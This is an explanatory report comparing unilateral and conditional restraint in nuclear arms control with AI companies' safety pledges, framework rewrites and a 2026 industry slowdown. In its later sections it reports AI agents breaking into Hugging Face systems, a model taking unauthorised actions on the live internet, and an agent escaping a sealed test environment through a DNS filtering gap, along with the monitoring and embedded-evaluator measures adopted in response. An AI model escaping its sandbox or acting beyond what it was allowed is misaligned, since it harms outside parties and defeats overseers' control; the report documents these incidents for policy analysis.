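On 27 September 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and warheads for short-range ground-launched missiles, roughly 2,000 weapons. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use on or near a battlefield, from its ships and attack submarines. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same but did not make the American steps depend on its reply.

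The first results came the next day, when crews at 11 American bases took their bombers off alert (Koch, 2012, *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*). For the first time in over 30 years, no American bomber was on alert.

Gorbachev answered after eight days, promising to destroy the same kinds of ground-based weapons, remove tactical nuclear weapons from ships and stop nuclear tests for a year. Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended these promises for Russia in January 1992. Estimates of the Soviet tactical arsenal at the time ranged from about 15,000 to 22,000 warheads, so Moscow promised to give up far more weapons than Washington did. The total American stockpile, including long-range weapons, fell by half between 1990 and 1994, according to Koch.

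Both governments had their own reasons to withdraw these weapons. Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*, write that Moscow's main concern was keeping control of tactical weapons in Central Asia and the Caucasus as the Soviet Union weakened. American officials had much the same concern.

Without a treaty to negotiate, the two sides could move quickly, but their promises were left open to dispute. Corin's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* describes them as politically rather than legally binding, with no means of verification. In 2004 an American official, Stephen Rademaker, said Russia had not fully kept its promises about ground-based weapons. The Russian foreign ministry replied that these had been gestures of goodwill, not obligations. The American government has since repeated the accusation. It estimates that Russia has between 1,000 and 2,000 tactical warheads,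 while the United States has about 200.

### The anti-satellite pledge of 2022

In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, creating more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track. The following April, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would no longer conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched from Earth. The promise was unconditional, but she invited other countries to make the same promise.

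The United States had already shown in 2008 that it could hit a satellite with a missile, and its pledge not to destroy satellites in missile tests allowed it to keep such missiles and test them without hitting anything. By the end of 2023, 36 other countries had made the same promise. Russia, China and India, the only other countries to have destroyed satellites with missiles, had not. In December 2022 the United Nations General Assembly voted 155 to 9 for a resolution against these tests. Russia and China opposed it, arguing for a broader treaty on weapons in space, and India abstained. Debris would make a breach easy to detect, but most of the countries that joined had no such tests to give up.

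### Russia's offer to keep the New START limits

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, which ended any prospect of inspections, but said it would respect the limits. In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to keep to them for a year after the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, if the United States did the same.

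This proposal was closer to a reciprocal commitment than to Osgood's method, because Russia would not go first. President Donald Trump called it a good idea in October 2025 but eventually turned it down (Arms Control Association, *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?*, 2026). He wanted a new agreement that included China. China has less reason to accept limits, since its arsenal is still by far the smallest of the three (Brandon Sun, *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*, 2026).

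New START expired on schedule. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. When that period ended, there were still no talks, and a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that Moscow saw no point in making further offers (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In July, Russia's ambassador in Geneva said that Washington was not yet talking of directly increasing its warheads but was ready to put stored ones back into service, Mamrov (2026) reported in *Гатилов* for Russian state media.

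Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

### The dispute over new nuclear tests

The test halt that Gorbachev declared in October 1991 fared better than his first. Congress imposed an American halt a year later, and neither the United States nor Russia has announced a nuclear explosion since. China stopped in 1996, when the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature. The treaty has 179 ratifications but is not in force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 to match the American position. The great powers' restraint therefore depends largely on separate voluntary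 promises.

In October 2025 Trump ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. The Department of Energy, not the Pentagon, tests nuclear weapons, and it does so constantly in various ways (Lewis and Stein 2025, *A Return to Nuclear Testing*). Other officials did not make clear whether Trump meant nuclear explosions. A week later Putin said Russia would respond if the United States or another member of the treaty carried out a full test. In September 2026 the Russian foreign ministry called American preparations a direct threat to the moratorium (Zakharova 2026, *Захарова выразила тревогу из-за подготовки США к ядерным испытаниям*).

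Experts interviewed by Losey (2025) expected other countries to follow if the United States resumed full nuclear tests, which would help those countries catch up in nuclear knowledge. The United States has carried out more than 1,000 tests and China 45, so China might learn more from a new round than the United States would.

Testing "on an equal basis" also requires knowing what others are doing. The United States alleges that China tests in secret, possibly by "decoupling", or setting off an explosion in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. Trevithick (2026) reported in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* that American scientists set off conventional explosives in a tunnel to learn how to recognise such tests. Critics of the 1958 halt also warned about hidden underground explosions.

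### Why some offers were answered

| First move | Cost to the country that moved | Condition | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet test halt, 1958 | Low at first, just after a test series | The US and Britain also stop | More tests, then a joint halt after seven months |
| US halt to atmospheric tests, 1963 | Low, underground tests continued | Other states also refrain | Soviet steps within days, a treaty in eight weeks |
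| Soviet test halt, 1985 | Almost 19 months without tests | Continues if the US joins | The US kept testing |
| US warhead withdrawals, 1991 | About 2,000 weapons it no longer wanted | None | Soviet withdrawals promised after eight days |
| US anti-satellite pledge, 2022 | Low | None | 36 countries by the end of 2023, but no other country that had carried out such a test |
| Russian New START offer, 2025 | None unless the US agreed | The US keeps the limits | Refused |

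Six cases cannot establish a rule, and these are not a random sample. Historians remember offers that produced a treaty or failed conspicuously, while small gestures that a rival ignored may leave little trace. McDonnell's study has the same weakness. It uses three early Cold War cases to argue that nuclear cooperation is more likely to begin and last when neither side expects a relative advantage, leaders think years ahead, and cheating is hard to hide. But the 1958 halt began although it would have preserved an American lead, and McDonnell finds it puzzling that the Soviet Union proposed it.

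The size of the sacrifice does not explain which offers succeeded. Kennedy got a treaty after giving up very little, but Reagan offered nothing in return for Gorbachev's 19-month halt in nuclear tests. A large sacrifice can show that the leader making it is sincere, but Reagan's government wanted to carry out nuclear tests even if Gorbachev was sincere.

Governments replied more readily when the restraint also suited them. In 1963 both governments could accept a ban that let them test underground, and in 1991 both wanted tighter control of tactical weapons. In 2026 the United States did not want limits that left out China. But this explanation is partly circular, because outsiders infer a government's wishes from its reply.

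Verification seems to have mattered more for sustaining restraint than for getting a first reply. The Soviet Union answered Bush within days although neither side could check the other's promises, and the United States and Russia have argued about compliance since. The 1958 testing halt weakened as Americans lost confidence that they could detect underground tests. By contrast, neither superpower tested in the atmosphere again after signing the 1963 treaty, which each could monitor from outside the other's territory.

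An AI company that slows down alone, as Anthropic did in some respects in 2026, could follow Osgood by choosing a step that rivals can check. But even a rival that believes the company has slowed down may not do the same while a third company keeps racing. Similarly, the United States would not accept arms limits with Russia that left China free to build.

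## What became of AI companies' written safety pledges

AI companies have made written promises about safety since at least 2018, long enough to see which promises lasted. Most began as unconditional or if-then commitments. Researchers have checked them by scoring how fully companies kept them and by comparing successive versions of the same text.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to attack their own models in search of flaws (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect model weights from theft, and label AI-generated images and sound. These promises did not depend on what other companies did, and there was no penalty for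 breaking them.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the original wording. Two researchers independently scored all 16 companies on what each had published about itself by the end of 2024. The two researchers agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

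The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came top with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, while Apple came last with 13. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the paper gives an average of 17 percent if Palantir gets no marks and 23 percent if it gets full marks. They did next worst on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, with an average of 34 percent.

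A low score may only mean that a company did not disclose what it did. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and companies have good reason not to describe how they protect their model weights. High scores can also mislead. Companies averaged 92 percent on labelling AI-generated content, but half of them made no audio or image models and so met the commitment without doing anything. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse.

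The scores also cannot show whether the promises changed anything. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they would have done anyway to sell the models. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent, and the eight that joined in September averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. The July text also covered only models more powerful than any then available, so a company behind the leaders had promised very little. The September text instead compared each new model with the company's own best one.

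### The Seoul commitments of 2024

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below those thresholds. Twenty companies eventually signed. The frameworks were due by February 2025, but *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20, including all three Chinese companies, still had not published one that November.

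*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 34 percent for Anthropic to 8 percent for Cohere, with a median of 18 percent. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 frameworks would have scored 54 percent. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which covers companies' conduct as well as their policies, gave no company a grade above C+ in December 2025.

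These framework scores measure what companies wrote down, and a company may be more or less careful in practice than its document suggests. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company outside the five leading developers. One explanation Stelling and colleagues offer is that such companies can promise more because they are under less pressure to act on it.

The Seoul promise not to deploy dangerous models has no stated exception for when rivals deploy them, but each company sets its own thresholds for what counts as dangerous. According to Stelling and colleagues, Google DeepMind judged dangerous capabilities relative to "widely available" models, and Meta's threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat. A company with a threshold like Meta's can release a dangerous model without breaking the Seoul promise if a rival has already released a similar one.

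Two companies rewrote their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them. In February 2025, xAI promised to have outsiders test its safeguards and to notify law enforcement immediately in some cases. By August, it had dropped the first promise and weakened the second to say that it "may notify" the authorities. The second version of Google DeepMind's framework set one threshold at AI research progressing, for example, twice as fast as between 2020 and 2024. The third version, published in September 2025, replaced this with research "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Neither company published a clear justification for such changes, so outsiders could not tell whether it had learned something or lowered its standards.

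### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels by how dangerous they could be, with stronger safeguards for each higher level. As GovAI summarises it, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described this as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection.

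Anthropic's promise had an exception from the start. In 2023 the company wrote that it might loosen the restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, but only after consulting governments. Its example was a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent.

Version 2, in October 2024, had a much wider exception. If another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards because Anthropic would be adding little to the risk. It would then publicly acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. The promise to pause included this exception for 16 months before Anthropic replaced the promise.

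| Version | Date | Main change to Anthropic's promises |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Promises to pause if safeguards are not ready, except in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Allows weaker safeguards if a rival lacks them; extends the time between tests from three months to six |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Drops a promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excludes theft by sophisticated insiders from the threats that level 3 security must withstand |
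| 3.0 | February 2026 | Replaces the general promise to pause with company plans and duties that depend on competitors |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | States that Anthropic may also pause in other cases |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Lets the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Clarifies when AI research counts as automated, which narrows one trigger for delay |

Version 3.3, in May 2026, mainly revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons.

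Some of these changes followed lapses that Anthropic reported itself. In 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of other tests. It judged the danger minimal and gave itself more time between tests. Version 2.2 of its policy took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with level 3 protection. Anthropic said it excluded insiders because criminals were more likely to get dangerous help by tricking a public model than by stealing its weights. Outsiders cannot tell whether the company could have met the original standard in time.

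The timing of version 3.0 raises a similar question. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that a crossing was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. If the model had crossed it, the existing policy would have required Anthropic to make a case that it had dealt with the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, and two weeks later it replaced the policy with version 3.0.

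### When Anthropic must now delay

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of other developers from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could automate AI research, for example, Anthropic plans to run ambitious security projects and keep comprehensive logs of its own AI development. It also recommends that every developer be able to argue convincingly that even a leading state could not steal the models and cause a catastrophe with them, but it does not promise to meet that standard if others do not.

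An appendix contains the duties that depend on competitors. They are the same in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July:

| Situation | Must Anthropic delay? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Yes, until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
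| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Yes, until its own protection is at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Not necessarily, but it must make a significant effort to match it |
| Any other case | No, though it would "strongly consider" pausing |

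Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are all close to a highly capable model, and one rival has weak safeguards. Anthropic has no duty to delay, because it is not clearly ahead and not all of its competitors are careful. The pressure to race is also strongest in this situation, and keeping the 2023 promise would have hurt Anthropic the most.

The second case works like a threshold pledge that takes effect only if everyone joins, so each competitor that nears the frontier makes it less likely to apply. Uncertainty also favours going ahead, because both duties to delay require good evidence about competitors, which Anthropic expects it will often lack. A rival can partly change this by publishing proof of its own safeguards, which might oblige Anthropic to wait until its safeguards catch up.

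The first case requires Anthropic to show restraint when doing so would hurt it least. That restraint can still be valuable, as the leading country's 12-month pause was in Gan's two-country model.

Both duties also depend on the definition of "highly capable". A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The definition is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, and automated research is a plausible cause. In July Anthropic clarified that this second test is not met while overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI. A model could therefore do a large share of the company's research without triggering either duty.

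If Anthropic goes ahead with a risky model largely because rivals pose similar risks, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the decision. The company must also publish its comparison with competitors and explain what it did to encourage regulation. These requirements make it harder to use rivals as an excuse, but the board can change the policy after consulting the trust.

### The argument over version 3

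Anthropic justified the change by arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead.

Another argument was about honesty, since a company that must stop if its model proves dangerous has a reason to interpret the test results generously. Holden Karnofsky, who had suggested an escape clause in his 2024 primer and had since joined Anthropic, supported the rewrite.

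Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also thinks the company can do more good by staying at the front. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He writes that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Unlike the 2023 policy, this statement includes no test for when the company should stop.

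Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, included the rewrite in a list of Anthropic's failings in October 2026, saying it abandoned unilateral commitments to slow or stop. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), summarises Amodei's reply, which defended the rewrite as necessary for flexibility and listed sacrifices the company had made for safety in the past year, including strict filters against biological weapons, support for California's AI law and a delay to its Mythos model. Mowshowitz agreed that these sacrifices were substantial, but thought that other considerations had forced Anthropic to make several of them.

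Anthropic did not demonstrably break the old promise, because it amended the policy before announcing that any model had triggered a pause. The policy had always allowed amendments, but that made the promise weak and is little comfort to anyone who took the company at its word in 2023. Amodei's list shows that Anthropic will make sacrifices for safety, though mostly ones it chose at the time. In November 2026 it delayed a new model by six weeks to strengthen its safeguards (CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026), but rivals and governments could not have counted on that delay.

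Anthropic has kept some of the smaller promises that replaced the pause. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a plan to build, by January 2027, an internal system at least as good as hundreds of outside testers at getting past the company's biological and chemical weapons filters. Anthropic reported success in October 2026, almost three months early. It had chosen a goal it thought it could probably reach, and it could have revised that goal without breaking any formal commitment.

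### Rival clauses at other companies

Google DeepMind made a similar distinction a year before Anthropic. In February 2025 it recommended some protections for the whole industry, and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protection. According to Stelling and colleagues, Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework also lets the company justify releasing a model on the grounds that it adds little to the risk competitors already pose.

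| Clause | What sets it off | What the company may or must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | An extreme emergency, such as a reckless rogue state | May loosen its restrictions |
| Anthropic, 2024 | A rival passes a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or is about to | May lower its safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Others do not adopt similar protections | May not adopt them either |
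| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | May adjust its safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Competitors already pose similar risks | May count only the risk it adds |
| Anthropic, 2026 | All relevant competitors can show that risk is contained | Must match them, and delay until it does |

Only the last of these clauses requires a company to do more when its rivals are careful, while the others let it do less when its rivals are not. A reciprocal pledge could encourage restraint by offering restraint in exchange, but a clause that only permits weaker safeguards gives rivals nothing in return for being careful.

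OpenAI attached the most conditions to its clause. Before making an adjustment, it must confirm that the danger has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the rival's. The clause applies only after a rival's release, so its trigger is stricter than that of Anthropic's 2024 clause, which a forecast about a rival could trigger.

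Even so, the least careful company can lead the others to weaken their safeguards. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 90 percent of dangerous requests and a rival releases an equally capable model that blocks 40 percent. OpenAI could drop to 50 percent and still block more than the rival. It might also judge that this adds little risk, since criminals can already use the rival's model. If several companies reason this way, criminals will have several poorly safeguarded models to choose from, and fixing one company's safeguards will still leave them the others.

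Stelling and colleagues also report that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, defends such clauses because fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors proceed with weaker safeguards. Customers might move to the laxer model, and the world would be no safer. This is a better argument for relaxing a safeguard against misuse than for ignoring the danger of losing control of a model, because a rival's equally dangerous model does not remove the risk from a company's own.

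### Older promises by OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's 2018 charter contains an unusual commitment to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. It gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger.

OpenAI's promise to stop competing with another project was not reciprocal, because that project would owe OpenAI nothing. OpenAI was then a small nonprofit laboratory and had much less to give up than it does now. In 2026 it was still competing with Anthropic and Google. That does not prove a breach, because OpenAI can decide that a rival does not share its values, is not careful enough or is not close enough to building AGI.

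In July 2023 OpenAI said that over the next four years it would dedicate 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured to controlling superintelligent AI. It dissolved the team responsible in May 2024, after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team never received anything close to 20 percent and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

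Even this promise left room for argument. OpenAI set no yearly schedule, and the four years do not end until July 2027. The fraction also applied only to the computing power the company had secured by July 2023. If its computing power tripled every year, that fifth would be less than 1 percent of the total after three years. The promise was therefore hardest to keep in its first year, when computing power was scarce and the team reportedly went without it.

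Google promised not to develop AI for weapons in the AI principles it published in June 2018, after thousands of employees objected to a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. That October it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit the principles. Google removed the promise in February 2025, more than six years after making it. Two of its executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, pointed to global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead.

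### Cost, vagueness and competition

| Promise | Original form | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Unconditional | Partly kept, as far as public evidence shows |
| Publishing a framework, Seoul, 2024 | Unconditional | Kept by 12 of 20 companies by late 2025 |
| Anthropic's pause, 2023 | If-then, with an emergency exception | Abandoned as a general rule and partly made reciprocal |
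| Anthropic's internal testing goal, 2026 | Unconditional, but revisable | Kept early |
| OpenAI's safeguards | If-then | Weakened by a rival clause |
| Google DeepMind's safeguards | If-then | Weakened, and partly dependent on rivals |
| xAI's outside testing, 2025 | Unconditional | Abandoned within six months |
| OpenAI's help for a safer project, 2018 | Depends on a rival's progress | Never used |
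| OpenAI's 20 percent of computing power, 2023 | Unconditional | Apparently abandoned |
| Google's weapons ban, 2018 | Unconditional | Kept for more than six years, then abandoned |

How much a company had to give up explains more of this pattern than vagueness or competition does by itself. Companies readily described what their models could do, and 12 of them published frameworks that left most of the important decisions to their own executives. They were less reliable when a promise meant giving up scarce computing power, military contracts or their competitive position. But there was still no public evidence that half of the 16 White House signatories offered rewards for reporting flaws in AI, although such rewards cost a large company little, and Google kept its weapons ban when doing so was expensive.

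Vagueness matters more for how a promise ends. A company that no longer wants to keep a clear promise must either rewrite it or risk an obvious breach. Breaches of vague promises are harder to prove, because nobody can easily show that a company has failed to "protect children" or has overlooked a "safety-conscious" rival. Precise promises are therefore over-represented among the known failures, but this is not a reason for companies to make vaguer ones.

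Anthropic and Google said they made their most important changes because of competition. Competition does make restraint harder, but it is also a convenient excuse. When Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, it acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer stopped while careless ones went on, had not yet arisen. OpenAI's safety team lost computing power to other work within the company, though that work included products meant to beat competitors. If competition were the main cause, companies should be willing to restore strict promises once their rivals slow down.

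## The AI slowdown of 2026: unilateral steps and conditional offers

AI companies had weakened or dropped many of their written safety promises by early 2026. Later that year some of them slowed down without having promised to, and their leaders asked governments to slow the whole industry. The companies called this pacing.

| Date | What happened | Kind of act |
|---|---|---|
| June | Anthropic calls for a verifiable option to pause | Request for a shared mechanism |
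| July | 1,171 employees ask the US government to help create ways of slowing AI | Request for a shared mechanism |
| July–August | OpenAI and Anthropic each pause some training after security incidents | Unilateral act, not promised beforehand |
| 12 September | Anthropic promises to admit embedded evaluators | Unconditional commitment |
| 12 September | OpenAI says it will do the same | Unconditional commitment, made in reply |
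| 12 September | Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis praise Anthropic's plan | Endorsement |
| 25 September | OpenAI pauses training again | Unilateral act that lasts until OpenAI is satisfied with its safeguards |
| 29 September | Six companies sign a White House accord | Unconditional commitments made together |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces a six-week delay and a 14-day waiting period | Unilateral act and experiment |
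| 30 November | Anthropic's chief executive proposes limits in law | Request for rules that bind everyone |

### A request from employees

In its June call, Anthropic made no commitment about its own pace. It asked for a way to verify a pause, which is needed only if others will rely on that pause and would make reciprocal commitments possible.

The July statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI research. Its signers, who included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies within hours.

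Signing required little, because the signatories asked for the ability to slow down without committing to use it. But John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, thought the statement helped establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. In an assurance game, learning that a rival's chief scientist wants a way to slow down could make a company slightly more confident that the rival would hold back too.

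### Pauses after models broke out

During an internal test at OpenAI, several of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. The pause covered some of the company's training and lasted two weeks.

Anthropic disclosed around 1 September that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. It acted after two incidents, including one in which its Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a British government test. Since April, the company had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work. Reassigned teams had to meet security criteria before they could return to their old jobs, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took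 unauthorized actions* (2026).

Both companies paused because of what their own models had done. Those incidents could explain the pauses without the July statement, which some people in the industry credited. Anthropic announced its pause afterwards, so no rival could have relied on it when deciding whether to slow down. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step, but that the industry needed predictable, verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions.

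OpenAI did adopt a more predictable rule. Its new monitoring tools alert staff to worrying behaviour by a model within 30 minutes and automatically pause the activity if nobody resolves the alert in that time. This works like a small, automatic if-then commitment, though OpenAI can still change the tools.

### One Saturday in September

On 12 September Amodei published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He warned that AI agents, models that act on their own, might take over the entire internet in as little as six months. He proposed three steps:

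1. Frontier companies would give outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access.
2. Companies and democratic governments would agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress.
3. The United States would seek coordination with China.

Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did. The other two were proposals for reciprocal restraint, which Anthropic could not carry out alone.

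*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk, whose company xAI had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, replied "Dario is right" within about an hour. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed 90 minutes later that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development. That evening Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, said the essay's direction was correct but the details needed work.

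Musk and Hassabis promised nothing specific, so their replies were endorsements, or cheap talk in Farrell and Rabin's sense. Altman went further, calling embedded evaluators a "great idea" and saying OpenAI would admit them too, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He added that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to work on safety.

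Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. The delay could have been a costly signal, but later that month news organisations reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, so it did not cut the company off from new money.

### OpenAI's second pause

On 25 September OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. According to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), the company used the document to announce a pause in training and evaluating its newest models, and in any use in which they could operate other software. ChatGPT and the service OpenAI sells to developers continued as normal.

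The document described an incident from five days earlier. An agent in a sealed test environment found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and used it to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and staff received it three minutes later. OpenAI said it would abandon that training run and start a new one with more measures to keep the model on task.

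OpenAI set no end date for its training pause. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Because the pause depended on OpenAI's confidence in its own safeguards, rivals could not tell how long it would last, and OpenAI could end it regardless of what they did. One LessWrong commenter later guessed that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by around six weeks that autumn.

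### The White House accord

President Donald Trump had meanwhile said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". On 29 September he and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

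- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment, including whether it hacks into systems unintentionally.
- A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator also checks the controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees this work and receives the auditors' reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord created no legal requirements and included no penalty for a breach. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes its terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves".

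The six companies signed the accord together, but it is not reciprocal in the way the Geneva Protocol is, because each company's duties apply whether or not the others keep theirs. Signing together did reduce one risk of going first, since a company that believed its five co-signatories could expect them to pay for outside auditors too.

Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. The same day, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Internal controls like those in the accord would not help much if executives ignored the results.

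### What evaluators were promised and what they got

Embedded evaluators are the clearest test of whether rivals copy a unilateral step, because Anthropic described the promised access in some detail. Evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training process as well as its finished models. Amodei called this the key step in making any pacing promise verifiable, and compared it to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

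Working inside the company matters for external evaluators because some dangers arise long before a model is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

Anthropic began by partnering with the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) stated that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in the capacity to evaluate AI. On 15 October, 33 days after Amodei's promise, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had started to receive employee-like access. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the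 team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions.

On 16 November, 65 days after Altman's promise, OpenAI followed with agreements for four organisations to assess its work. Apollo Research would send six people for four months to look for signs that models were working against their developers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study of OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR would examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, and Goodfire would study what happens inside the models.

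| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Promise in September | Continuing, employee-like access | The same |
| Time until outsiders had access or an agreement | 33 days | 65 days |
| What outsiders received | Workspace, company equipment and internal tools | Selected models, records and tools for each assessment |
| Limits on publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions | OpenAI can request redactions, though not just because a finding is unfavourable, under Apollo's terms |

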